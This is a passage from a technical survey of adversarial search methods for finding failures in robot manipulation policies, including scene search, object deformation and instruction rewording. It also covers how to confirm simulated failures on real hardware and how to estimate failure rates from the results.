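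Zhao and colleagues use CMA-ES, an algorithm of this kind. It draws scenes from a bell-shaped distribution, initially centred on the default scene. After each group of eight scenes, it moves the centre towards those with the most failures and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to more failures. If the policy often fails when the camera is low and the light is far to the left, later groups will tend to combine the two.

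Used alone, CMA-ES tends to settle on a few arrangements and return many versions of each. Zhao and colleagues counter this with quality diversity, a kind of search that collects good solutions of different types. They record the activity that each scene produces inside the policy's network and compress it to two numbers, which place the scene in one cell of a 100-by-100 grid. Every cell has a threshold t that starts at 0. A scene with failure rate F earns:

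reward = F − t

The threshold then rises to 0.9t + 0.1 × max(F, t). The first scene in a cell with a failure rate of 0.75 scores 0.75. After ten such scenes, the threshold is about 0.49 and the next one scores only 0.26. A scene with a failure rate of 0.5 in an empty cell would then score almost twice as much. If no scene in a group exceeds its threshold, the search restarts from the worst scene in an occupied cell.

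The two numbers capture about half of the variation in the network's activity, so the grid can treat scenes as similar when they differ in other ways. Even so, when Zhao and colleagues compared random sampling, plain CMA-ES and the quality-diversity search at 3,200 rollouts each, the quality-diversity search produced the most varied scenes for all three policies they tested. Plain CMA-ES found about as many failing scenes for the weaker policies. For π0.5, the hardest to defeat, the quality-diversity search found more, probably because unusual scenes gave it new starting points.

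The researchers also measured how useful the variety is by retraining π0.5 on its own successes in the scenes from each search, then testing it on scenes held back from the quality-diversity search. Its success rate there rose from 38.0 percent to 81.8 with training on that search's scenes, 70.5 with scenes from plain CMA-ES, and 61.8 with random scenes. This comparison favours the quality-diversity search, because its training and test scenes came from the same source. On scenes from plain CMA-ES, the policy trained on CMA-ES's own scenes did better, at 69.2 percent against 58.0. Retraining helped π0-FAST much less, raising its success rate on the quality-diversity scenes only from 54.8 to 56.1 percent.

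### Changing the shape of an object

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) deform the object that the robot handles and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. They tested a program that chooses grasps for 22 household objects, a policy that opens drawers, and two policies that insert a USB plug into a socket. One of the plug policies receives only numerical readings, such as the arm's pose and a slightly inaccurate target position, and the other also uses depth images.

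An object in a simulator is a mesh, a surface of small triangles that meet at corner points. Moving every corner independently would crumple the surface, so the adversary moves only a few, called handle points. Other corners, called anchor points, stay fixed. On a bottle, moving handle points at the neck inwards while the base is anchored would narrow the neck.

A vision-language model, GPT-4o, can choose the handles. The software marks 25 points on the object and shows the model four views of it. A first prompt asks which groups of points would change the shape meaningfully, for example by widening the rim of a bowl. A second asks the model to rank the groups, giving priority first to shapes that exist in the real world and then to those likely to make the robot fail. The model did poorly on unfamiliar industrial parts such as USB connectors, so users can also choose handles by hand.

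The rest of the surface has to follow the handles smoothly. Each triangle gets a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how it should stretch, shear and turn. Given all these matrices, J, the software finds the corner positions V that fit them best:

V* = argmin ‖L V − ∇ᵀA J‖² + λ ‖Kₐ V − Tₐ‖²

Here J stands for the matrices, not the policy's score. The original mesh fixes L and ∇ᵀA, which relate corner positions to the changes in each triangle. The first term makes the triangles follow their matrices. In the second, Kₐ picks out the anchors, Tₐ gives their required positions, and λ sets how firmly they stay there. The software then adjusts the matrices step by step until the handles reach their targets. Because neighbouring triangles share corners, pulling one handle also moves the surface around it.

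This takes about 22 seconds per shape. The mesh-editing method it comes from has a further stage that uses an image generator to make shapes look more natural. Goel and colleagues left out that stage because it takes ten minutes per shape and distorted the metal end of the USB plug.

The search itself is a population search:

1. Create ten shapes by moving the handles small random distances.
2. Run the policy on each shape in many parallel copies of the scene, 64 for grasping, with the object in a different position each time.
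3. Keep the shapes with the lowest success rates and copy them to refill the group of ten.
4. In each copy, choose half of the handles at random and move them slightly.
5. Repeat for ten rounds and return the worst shape found at any point.

Changing only half of the handles lets the search refine one part of a shape without losing another part that already causes failures. For grasping, the search tries 100 shapes per object with 64 attempts each, for a total of 6,400 simulated grasps. A search takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics card.

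A user can also limit the average distance that the handles move. If three handles move 2, 4 and 6 millimetres, the average is 4 millimetres. With a limit of 2 millimetres, the software halves all three movements without changing their directions. One handle can still move a long way if the others hardly move.

The table shows how much the worst shape reduced performance, as a percentage of performance on the original object. For example, a fall from 80 to 20 percent success is a 75 percent reduction. For drawers, performance is how far the drawer opens.

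| Task | Who chose the handles | Drop, no limit, % | Drop, limited movement, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 58.3 |
| Opening a drawer | People | 98.9 | 44.7 |
| Inserting a plug, no images | People | 74.0 | 60.9 |
| Inserting a plug, depth images | People | 71.7 | 43.4 |

GPT-4o did better than people at choosing handles for grasping (76.3 percent against 63.4) and worse for drawers (61.9 against 98.9).

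Goel and colleagues repeated the grasping tests with simpler versions of the method to find out which parts matter. In the table, "Simple rule" means software picked the handles at random from the marked points. "Added complexity" measures how much more irregular the surface became.

| Handles | Search | Drop, % | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | Random changes | 63.3 | 0.058 |
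| Simple rule | Population search | 68.4 | 0.035 |
| All marked points | Population search | 71.4 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o | Random changes | 65.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o | Population search | 76.3 | 0.041 |

Random changes to randomly chosen handles cut the robot's success by 63.3 percent, which is most of the total drop. Population search adds 5 points with those handles and 11 with handles that GPT-4o chose. Using every marked point gives the search more freedom but makes the shapes much more irregular, and so probably less like anything a robot would encounter.

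### Printed shapes and real robots

Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed some of the shapes. For the plug, they printed the original and two deformed versions, and an xArm 6 robot tried to insert each one 40 times. For grasping, they printed the original and one deformed version of both a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, and a Franka arm made 20 attempts at each.

| Object | Original, % success | Deformed, % success |
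|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first shape | 90 | 22.5 |
| USB plug, second shape | 90 | 55 |
| Mustard bottle | 80 | 30 |
| Screwdriver | 90 | 35 |

In simulation, the plug policy succeeded 25 percent of the time with the first shape and 45 percent with the second. The real success rates are close to these and in the same order. The drops are too large to be luck, although 40 trials leave a wide margin of error. For the first shape, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 38 percent.

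This is some of the best evidence that failures found by an adversary can happen outside simulation, but the test conditions favoured agreement between simulation and hardware. The simulator needed each shape split into convex pieces to compute contact, and the researchers printed that split version. This made the real object's shape match the simulated one and removed a common source of false alarms. The researchers also chose which shapes to print, so four successes out of four don't show what share of all the failures found by the search would occur on hardware.

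The researchers also retrained the plug policy separately for each shape, using reinforcement learning in simulation with both that shape and the original plug. They deployed the retrained policies on the real robot without further training.

| Plug policy | First shape, % | Second shape, % | Original plug, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 22.5 | 55 | 90 |
| Retrained on first shape | 90 | not tested | 85 |
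| Retrained on second shape | not tested | 82.5 | 95 |

The 90 percent success rate on the first shape also proves that the plug fits the socket, so the earlier failures came from the policy and not from an impossible task. But each policy was tested on no deformed shape other than the one it had trained on, so the results can't show whether it learned to handle unusual plugs in general or only that one.

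Training on the first shape probably reduced success with the original plug in simulation, although Goel and colleagues report that retraining did no harm. Success fell from 96 to 87.5 percent, and with 128 trials per test, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. On hardware, the difference between 85 and 90 percent could easily be chance.

### An adversary trained by reinforcement learning

The searches described so far start from scratch for each policy and task and produce a list of scenes. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a neural network to act as the adversary. In the simpler version, the network picks from a list of preset changes. For a task in which a robot lifts a cube, the list has 21 changes to the lighting, the sizes of the cube and table, and the colours of the cube, table and robot. The network applies changes one after another and earns a reward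 when the policy fails. After training, it chooses the most harmful changes most often, so the changes can be ranked by risk according to how often it chooses them.

A second version can also rank untested changes. Another network maps the image and a short description of each recorded rollout to a point in a 512-dimensional space, where failures lie close together. The adversary moves through this space, and each point it visits is assigned the outcome of the nearest recorded rollout. Training the adversary requires no new rollouts, but the failures it reports are only predictions, and confirming them requires running the policy.

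Sagar and colleagues tested the rankings on 500 pairs of rollouts, each with one success and one failure. Averaged over three tasks, the adversary identified the failure in 80.7 percent of pairs, compared with 54.3 percent for GPT-4o given five examples and 50 percent for guessing. For 21 unfamiliar changes, accuracy ranged from 61 to 80 percent across four simulated tasks. With a real UR5e arm, the adversary correctly ranked four objects by difficulty, which a random ordering would do one time in 24. One of the objects, a piece of bread, was not in its training data.

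The ranking also helped with retraining. A cube-lifting policy improved from 67.9 to 92.8 percent after training on the failures that the adversary ranked highest. Training on all known failures took seven times as much data and reached only 85.5 percent.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning was worth using. Training took about 12 hours per task on an H100 graphics card, and the comparisons included other reinforcement-learning algorithms, vision-language models and small image classifiers, but not random or population search. With only 21 preset changes, a tester could run each one 50 times, for a total of 1,050 rollouts, and measure every success rate to within about 14 percentage points.

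Reinforcement learning is easier to justify when the adversary has to act several times during a rollout, for instance by moving a cup whenever the gripper comes near. The best action then depends on what the robot has just done, so a fixed list of values isn't enough.

### Rewriting the instruction

An instruction has no numerical properties to adjust, so the methods above do not apply to it directly. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o as the adversary. GPT-4o receives an image of the scene and a short name for the task, such as "open_drawer", and writes a set of instructions that a person might give. It writes five such sets, and the software keeps the most varied one. The robot attempts each instruction in that set, and those it fails to carry out go into the next prompt as examples.

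| Policy and benchmark | Original instructions, % success | GPT-4o's instructions, % success |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser on CALVIN | 90 | 53 |
| 3D-Diffuser on RLBench | 79 | 3 |
| OpenVLA picking up a can in SIMPLER | 76 | 30.8 |

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase CALVIN's own instructions, and 3D-Diffuser succeeded with 66.9 percent of those. The search therefore found harder wording than ordinary paraphrasing did. 3D-Diffuser failed every time it was told to "grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself," although a person would understand that this means opening a drawer. Instructions that made 3D-Diffuser fail often made GR-1 fail too, even though the search had never run GR-1.

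The second and third rows involve no adaptive search. The first batch of instructions caused so many failures that Karnik and colleagues did not use them to generate more. Those results show how sensitive the policies were to unfamiliar wording, and any varied set of instructions might have caused similar failures. The policies date from 2024, and newer ones may fail less often.

Some of the instructions are unfair because a robot could follow them exactly and still fail. One is "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can", but the robot fails if it doesn't also lift the can. Another is to open a drawer fully, but the actual task is to push something into the drawer. Someone needs to check that each instruction matches the success rule before counting the failures.

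The same work gives examples of harmless instructions that led to harmful results. When told to reposition its base without moving the arm, a simulated robot knocked objects off the table. The researchers show such cases in pictures but do not say how often they occurred.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Example | What it varied | Cost | Variety of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Zhao and colleagues | 25 values, near the default | 3,200 rollouts | Low, because scenes stay near the default |
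| Even spread, then the border | Kim | 8 properties | 20,000 rollouts for one arm | Broad at first, then only borderline scenes |
| Surrogate | Kanwal and colleagues | Object, position, orientation | 200 rollouts | Similar to random sampling |
| Population search | Goel and colleagues | Positions of the handles | 6,400 grasps per object | Versions of one object |
| Quality diversity | Zhao and colleagues | 25 values | 3,200 rollouts | Higher than random sampling or plain CMA-ES |
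| Reinforcement learning | Sagar and colleagues | 21 preset changes | About 12 hours on an H100 | Limited mostly to the list |
| Language model | Karnik and colleagues | Wording | 270 instructions per round on CALVIN | Varied wording |

The amounts of computation these searches need are not directly comparable, because the tasks and policies differ. A tester can reasonably begin with a few hundred random scenes. If the policy fails in many of them, as OpenVLA did, the tester has enough failures to study, and a more elaborate search would add little. If failures are rarer and the scene has only a few properties, a surrogate is easy to add and takes little computation. For dozens of continuous values, a population search is more suitable, preferably with an archive like Zhao and colleagues' grid so that it doesn't keep returning the same failure.

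Combining methods can also make sense. For example, a tester could train a surrogate on random scenes, then start a population search from the scenes it predicts are riskiest. A language model can reword the instructions separately, and the tester can then try the worst wording in the worst scenes.

### Signs of a bad search

A search can find many failures that all come from a single weakness. For example, 200 failures might all show a gripper closing just short of a mug, with slightly different lighting each time. The average distance between scenes may not reveal this. If 100 failures form two tight groups of 50, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between them, the average distance is about 0.5, the same as for 100 failures that are all 0.5 apart. Grouping the failures and counting the groups is more informative, followed by watching a few rollouts from each group, because scenes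 that look different can still fail for the same reason.

Values that cluster at the edge of the permitted range are another warning. Suppose the adversary can set a bottle's mass between 0.3 and 1.0 kg, and 40 of its 50 failures lie above 0.95 kg. Random draws would put only three or four there. Heavy bottles are harder to hold, so the failures may be genuine, but they mainly reflect the tester's choice of limit. The tester can compare the limit with the heaviest bottle at the site, then fix the mass at an ordinary value and search the other properties. Some software also causes this clustering. For example, when Goel and colleagues' search proposes a shape that exceeds the movement limit, the software shrinks the change to exactly that limit.

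If a policy fails every attempt in most of the scenes, those scenes may be impossible. A reference controller can settle this, and so can a retrained policy if it succeeds. If even the first group of scenes produces no successes, the permitted range is probably too wide, as Zhao and colleagues' full range was for π0-FAST. When scenes were drawn evenly from that range, π0.5 had both successes and failures in about 179 of them, but OpenVLA-OFT did in only 29.

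The worst score may also be partly luck. If a search tests a robot 64 times on each of 100 shapes, and the robot's true success rate is 50 percent on every shape, the lowest measured rate will be about 34 percent on average. Reporting that minimum would suggest a weakness that doesn't exist. Rerunning the worst scenes with new random seeds and reporting only the new results removes this bias.

Finally, a search should be compared with random sampling. If a search finds 60 failures in 1,000 rollouts and random sampling finds 55, the search has added little. Both should use the same permitted range, the same failure criterion and the same total amount of simulation, including any rollouts that trained a surrogate or an adversary. The comparison should also be repeated several times, because one early failure found by chance can influence the rest of a search. Kanwal and colleagues ran each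 search ten times, and Zhao and colleagues ran theirs three times.

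## Confirming simulated failures on real hardware

A search returns scenes in which the simulated robot fails. How many of those failures would also occur on the real robot depends on the simulator's error rates and on how often the real robot fails.

Suppose a policy truly fails in 2 percent of scenes. The simulator reproduces 80 percent of those failures, but it also shows a failure in 3 percent of the scenes that are harmless in reality. In 10,000 scenes, this gives:

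| | Real robot fails | Real robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot fails | 160 | 294 (false alarms) |
| Simulated robot succeeds | 40 (missed failures) | 9,506 |

The simulator is right in 97 percent of the scenes. But it shows 454 failures, and only 160 of them, or 35 percent, are real. In general, if p is the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces and f the share of harmless scenes in which it shows a failure, then:

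share of simulated failures that are real = p s / (p s + (1 − p) f)

As developers improve the policy, false alarms make up more of the list, and the share of real failures drops to 12 percent once the policy fails in only 0.5 percent of scenes.

The simulator is probably also wrong more often near failures, because engineers mostly adjust simulators to match recordings of working robots. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes falls as highly chaotic, and its method for fitting a simulator to hardware recordings has no good way to include them. One humanoid robot could not walk backwards at all, and policies retrained in the fitted simulator failed in the same ways.

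### Why the worst cases can mislead

A tester who has time to run only ten scenes on hardware might choose the ten with the worst simulated scores. Those scores are bad partly because the robot behaves badly in those scenes and partly because simulator errors make its behavior look worse than it is. The same bias occurs whenever someone picks the extreme value from a set of noisy estimates.

Take the rule that a gripper must stay 10 centimetres from a person's hand. Suppose that the true margins average m = 10 centimetres across scenes, with a standard deviation σ of 4, and that the simulator adds errors with a standard deviation e of 3. If both follow a bell curve, then for a simulated margin x:

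expected true margin = m + (x − m) × σ² / (σ² + e²)

When the simulated margin is −5 centimetres, the expected true margin is +0.4 centimetres, and only about 43 percent of such scenes are real violations. Rerunning the scene with new random seeds doesn't help, because the simulator makes the same error each time.

With errors of this kind, failures with worse scores are more likely to be real. At a score of −8 centimetres, 74 percent are real. But simulators also have rare, severe faults, like the one that threw a can out of its basket, and these can produce the most extreme scores. Suppose 5 percent of the 160 real failures and 20 percent of the 294 false alarms involve extreme forces. A tester who picks only the extreme cases gets 8 real failures and 59 false alarms, so the share of real failures drops from 35 to 12 percent. Drawing scenes at random from the list avoids this drop.

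### The GoMentum study

An early model for confirming failures comes from self-driving cars. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) looked for failures in a simulated copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and then repeated some of them there with a real car. Both the real car, a Lincoln MKZ, and the simulated one ran the open-source driving software Apollo.

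In every test, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The safety rule required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2 percent broke the rule. The researchers drew these cases from fixed ranges, so the study doesn't measure the extra bias that an adaptive search can introduce.

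They then plotted the results and chose seven cases for the track: two failures (F), three marginal cases that passed but lay close to failures (M), and two safe cases surrounded by other passes (S). They avoided one group of failures because the track equipment could not easily reproduce it.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation, m | Closest distance in track runs, m | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
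| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of predicted failures were unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs is about 24 to 91 percent. Of the 15 runs of predicted passes, 14 were safe, with an interval of about 68 to 99.8 percent. These intervals were calculated as if the runs were independent, but the eight runs of predicted failures came from only two cases, so the true uncertainty is larger.

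The one unsafe run among the predicted passes came from M3, which had a larger simulated distance than the safe case S1. M3 counted as marginal only because similar cases had failed. A tester who looked at M3's score alone would have considered it one of the safest of the seven.

The distance was also a poor guide to severity. In the collision, the closest distance was 2.06 metres, because the front bumper is 2.1 metres ahead of the car's centre. A run of F2 came within 1.58 metres without a collision, which is possible because the car is much longer than it is wide. Measuring the distance between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian would fix this.

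Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons why the track and the simulator disagreed:

- GPS errors changed the car's starting position.
- A person started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended, because the equipment had no automatic trigger for this.
- The simulated car may have moved differently. It turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope.
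- The simulated laser scanner returned fewer points, and the simulated camera images were synthetic.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and the simulator, which changed its timing.

To separate errors in staging from errors in the simulator, the researchers measured how the dummy had actually moved in four track runs and re-simulated each run five times using those measurements. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in space or time. The real and simulated paths still differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, a large gap even after correcting for the dummy's timing. The repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulator is deterministic, so these differences came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

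Recordings from the track suggest why the car behaved unsafely. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Before the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so a case may have failed for one reason in simulation and another on the track.

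The work took eight people a full day, half of it for setting up and half for about 25 runs.

### Failures repeated on other robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall. The robot's walking controller had already proved itself in underground competitions. The adversary could change the speed commands and add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its tilt, and it made the robot lose its balance both in simulation and on hardware. When the researchers limited the error to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both. Matching results at both levels are better evidence than one reproduced fall, because they show that the robot's limit in simulation is close to its limit on hardware.

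This test was easier to reproduce on hardware than most, because software can feed the same sensor errors to a simulated and a real robot. The result shows that the real controller fails under this sequence of errors, but not that the real sensors will ever produce it. But Shi and colleagues measured tilt errors of almost 3 degrees during ordinary indoor walking, so errors of that size are realistic. They left pushes out of the hardware test because they couldn't reproduce them accurately, and they don't report how many hardware trials they ran.

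Software faults can also carry over well. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested how a search-and-rescue drone switches between flight modes. They found eight kinds of failure in simulation and tried six with a real drone. Four recurred, including one in which the drone switched rapidly between two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot took over. The other two involved geofences, virtual boundaries that a drone should not cross. The simulated drone had ignored or delayed the pilot's commands after crossing one, but the real drone obeyed. With six attempts, the 95 percent interval for the share of failures that carry over is 22 to 96 percent. Because both false alarms involved geofences, the researchers learned to distrust that part of the simulator.

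*GARL* (2023) reports that four of five kinds of simulated failure in a drone landing system also occurred in reality, though the real failures matched the simulated ones only loosely. In simulation, for example, the drone mistook a patch of ground or the wrong marker for its landing marker, while in the real test it mistook a person in a black hoodie for the marker. This confirms that the system can misidentify its marker, but not that it would fail in any particular simulated scene.

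In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the same tests in a simulator and on a one-sixteenth-scale physical car. They tested three neural networks that steer the car along a track. In some tests, they altered the camera images to mislead the network. These attacks caused 32 failures in simulation, and 22 of those tests also failed on the real car. The results varied widely by network, with failures carrying over in 12 of 12 tests for one, 10 of 12 for another and 0 of 8 for the third. The share of simulated failures that recur on hardware for one policy may therefore be a poor guide to the share for another, even with the same simulator and kind of attack.

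For robot arms, the closest evidence comes from two studies. Goel and colleagues printed four deformed objects, and Google DeepMind's researchers re-created two dangerous scenes from a video model. Neither group reported a confirmation rate.

### Failures repeated in a second simulator

Running a failure in a second simulator costs much less than staging it on real hardware. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested a pedestrian detection system in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A search in each produced 400 critical scenes, which the researchers then ran in the other simulator. Only 78 of the 229 unsafe scenes from PreScan were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 unsafe scenes from Pro-SiVIC were also unsafe in PreScan. In many of the scenes whose result changed, the pedestrian no longer came close to the car, so the simulators differed in simple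 motion as well as detection.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping software leaves its lane. They counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all five repeats in a simulator that the search had not used. On average, 47 percent of the failures from searches in one simulator were valid, compared with 70 percent when the search ran every road in two simulators. The comparison favours the two-simulator search, because its failures had to recur in only one other simulator instead of two. The results also depended heavily on the software. With the same pair of simulators, 99 percent of the failures were valid for one lane-keeping network and 25 percent for another.

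| Study | Failures found in | Repeated in | Failures that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Driving simulator | Real car | 5 of 8 runs, from 2 cases |
| Stocco and colleagues | Driving simulator | Small physical car | 22 of 32 image attacks |
| Chambers and colleagues | Drone simulator | Real drone | 4 of 6 kinds |
| *GARL* | Drone simulator | Real drone, partly while hovering | 4 of 5 kinds |
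| *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* | PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 |
| *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* | Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 |
| Sorokin and colleagues | One driving simulator | Two others | 47 percent |

These rates count different things, from single runs to kinds of failure, so their average would be meaningless. None comes from a robot arm handling objects, where contact could lower the rate.

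A second simulator can also be wrong when the first is right. If PreScan shows a failure and Pro-SiVIC does not, the tester cannot tell from the comparison which is correct, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test first than for discarding failures. The choice of simulators matters too. In *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, Shrinah and Eder (2025) search for unsafe drone flights in a simplified version of a simulator, which runs about ten times faster than the full version, and then check the failures in the full version. This saves time, but the two versions may share errors.

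### A procedure for confirming failures

The following steps combine the methods in these studies.

1. **Vary the physics slightly.** Run each failure about 20 times in the original simulator, drawing mass, friction and starting positions from the range of measurement error. Also halve the time step. If the failure often disappears, label the scene borderline. A bottle that slips only because the simulated friction is a little too low will hold in most of these runs.
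2. **Try a second engine.** Record whether the failure recurs, but keep some of the scenes on which the engines disagree.
3. **Group similar failures.** Chambers and colleagues group failed tests automatically and examine two from each group, the most typical one and the one farthest from the group's centre. For an unbiased confirmation rate, the tester also needs some scenes drawn at random.
4. **Choose the hardware scenes.** Include predicted failures, borderline cases and safe controls. The controls should have edits of similar size, or the staff will be able to guess which scenes are which.
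5. **Write down the predictions.** Fix the failure criterion, the number of runs and the rules for stopping a run before the first hardware test.
6. **Hide the predictions.** One person assigns each scene a code and shuffles the order. The people who arrange the objects, start the robot and judge the result see only the code and the set-up instructions.
7. **Run each scene several times and measure it.** Record the actual positions, masses and timing.
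8. **Simulate the measured conditions.** If the new simulation agrees with the hardware, the original mismatch probably came from the staging. If it still disagrees, the simulator is probably at fault.

The first step can also reveal a failure's cause. In Chambers and colleagues' simulations, the drone failed to respond in every run when a pilot tried to take control within a second of the start of take-off. It failed in 65 percent of runs when the pilot tried after one to five seconds, and in none when the pilot tried later. Further analysis showed that the failures occurred only while the drone was still in one flight mode, so the field crew could test attempts to take control in that mode directly.

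Hiding the predictions from the testers matters most where people influence the result. At GoMentum, a person started the dummy by hand, and the researchers judged near-collisions by eye. Someone who expects a collision might start the dummy slightly early or count a close pass as a near-collision. The published accounts of the hardware tests discussed here do not describe hiding the predictions.

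Several runs are necessary because a real failure may not occur every time. F1 was unsafe in two of its four track runs, so a single run could easily have made it look like a false alarm. If a robot fails half the time in a scene, there is a 97 percent chance of at least one failure in five runs. The tester should run the controls equally often and compare failure rates, because a robot may sometimes fail in an ordinary scene too, and counting any single failure as confirmation would make that scene look dangerous.

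### Staging dangerous scenes

A dummy or prop has to look realistic to the robot's sensors as well as move correctly. Fremont and colleagues used a jointed pedestrian dummy, designed to look like a person to cameras and other sensors, on a platform that a motor pulled across the road. For tests of a robot arm, a soft artificial hand with a force sensor inside could replace a person's hand, and a blunt blade could replace a knife. To check that the policy responds to the prop as it does to the real object, the tester can switch off the arm's motors, show the cameras the prop and then the real object, and compare the movements the policy outputs.

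*GARL* describes a similar way to test for collisions without causing any. The drone hovered in place while its software planned a landing, and the researchers checked whether the planned path would hit an obstacle. This tests perception and planning but can't reveal collisions caused by the drone drifting off its path, so the researchers left one kind of collision untested.

Testers can also let the robot move but stop it before any damage occurs, as Shi and colleagues did with their walking robot. They should set the stopping point in advance, for example at a tilt from which the robot has never recovered. If an operator decides when to stop during the run, some recorded failures may be runs in which the robot would have recovered.

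Props also need the right weight. *AdvGrasp* (2025) 3D-printed objects designed to be hard to grasp, but the plastic was too light, so the researchers hollowed out the objects and added lead balls to bring each to 1 kilogram. With a grip force of 20 newtons, the robot lifted an ordinary soup can and dropped the altered version. To reproduce a simulated failure, a tester has to match the object's centre of mass and inertia as well as its total weight.

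Some scenes will remain too dangerous or too hard to stage. Chambers and colleagues left out one failure because the landing might have ended in a crash, and another because they couldn't control the GPS conditions. The tester should report such failures as unconfirmed and say how many there are. Counting them as false alarms would make the simulator look worse than it is, and omitting them could hide the most serious failures.

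### Failures the simulator never showed

Repeating all 454 simulated failures from the first example on hardware would not reveal the 40 real failures that the simulator missed, because the simulated robot succeeded in those scenes. The confirmation rate doesn't indicate how many real failures the simulator missed either. A second simulator that showed only 40 of the 200 real failures, along with 74 false alarms, would also have a confirmation rate of 35 percent, but it would miss 160 real failures.

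Simulation can miss many failures. In Stocco and colleagues' study, 25 of the 86 tests that passed in simulation failed on the small car. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple driving simulators with detailed ones. For one driving system, the two kinds of simulator gave the same result in 78.5 percent of scenes, but mostly because the system passed in both. Only 6.5 to 25.4 percent of the failures in one simulator were also failures in the other, depending on the driving system and the direction of the comparison. The researchers also reran a sample of the passes from the simple simulators in the detailed ones, and 16 to 20 percent failed, even though a trained classifier had predicted that the simulators would agree on those scenes.

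Running randomly chosen simulated passes on hardware gives an unbiased estimate of the missed failures but can take a long time. In the first example, only 40 of 9,546 simulated passes fail on hardware, so a random sample of 300 would have about a 72 percent chance of including at least one.

Stocco and colleagues tested a faster method. They measured each network's uncertainty about its steering during the simulated runs and selected the passes with uncertainty above the median for all simulated runs. These 42 tests contained 21 of the 25 missed failures, and the other 44 contained only four. Marginal passes are also a good choice, since M3 at GoMentum was one. Choosing scenes in these ways can reveal more missed failures, but estimating how common such failures are requires the random sample.

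A control scene also needs enough runs to reveal intermittent faults. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a drone fault that disrupted about one in seven real take-offs but never appeared in the simulator. Three test flights would have missed it 63 percent of the time, and the team would have needed 20 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

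## What the results can support: failure rates, comparisons and safety claims

A failure that recurs on hardware proves that the robot can fail in that scene, regardless of how the tester found the failure. Claiming a failure rate across the robot's tasks requires more evidence, because the rate depends on how often each condition occurs where the robot works (the deployment distribution). A claim that the robot is safe enough also depends on how much harm its failures cause and how much harm people will accept.

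A robot that does 50 tasks a day and fails in 2.6 percent of them will fail about 470 times a year. If one failure in 1,000 injures someone, the robot will cause an injury about every two years, and testing can't determine whether that rate is acceptable.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction from software engineering to self-driving cars. Debug testing looks for faults to fix, and usually ignores how often each fault would cause trouble in use. Acceptance testing estimates how reliable the product is, so it must account for how often each condition occurs. An adversarial search is a form of debug testing, so its raw failure rate does not estimate reliability.

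### From a search to a failure rate

Say a robot puts away glasses, and 1 percent of them are wet. It drops 60 percent of the wet glasses and 2 percent of the dry ones. Its true failure rate is:

0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0258, or 2.6 percent

An adversary will soon favour wet glasses. If it spends 90 percent of its tests on them, the failure rate in those tests is:

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.542, or 54 percent

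The robot is the same in both cases, just as the GR00T N1.6 policy did not change when Kanwal and colleagues' search lowered its success rate.

To recover the true rate, the tester calculates the failure rate f for each condition separately and weights it by w, the share of real use in which that condition occurs:

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

For conditions that vary continuously, such as mass, the sum becomes an integral. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the result the probability of failure per scenario.

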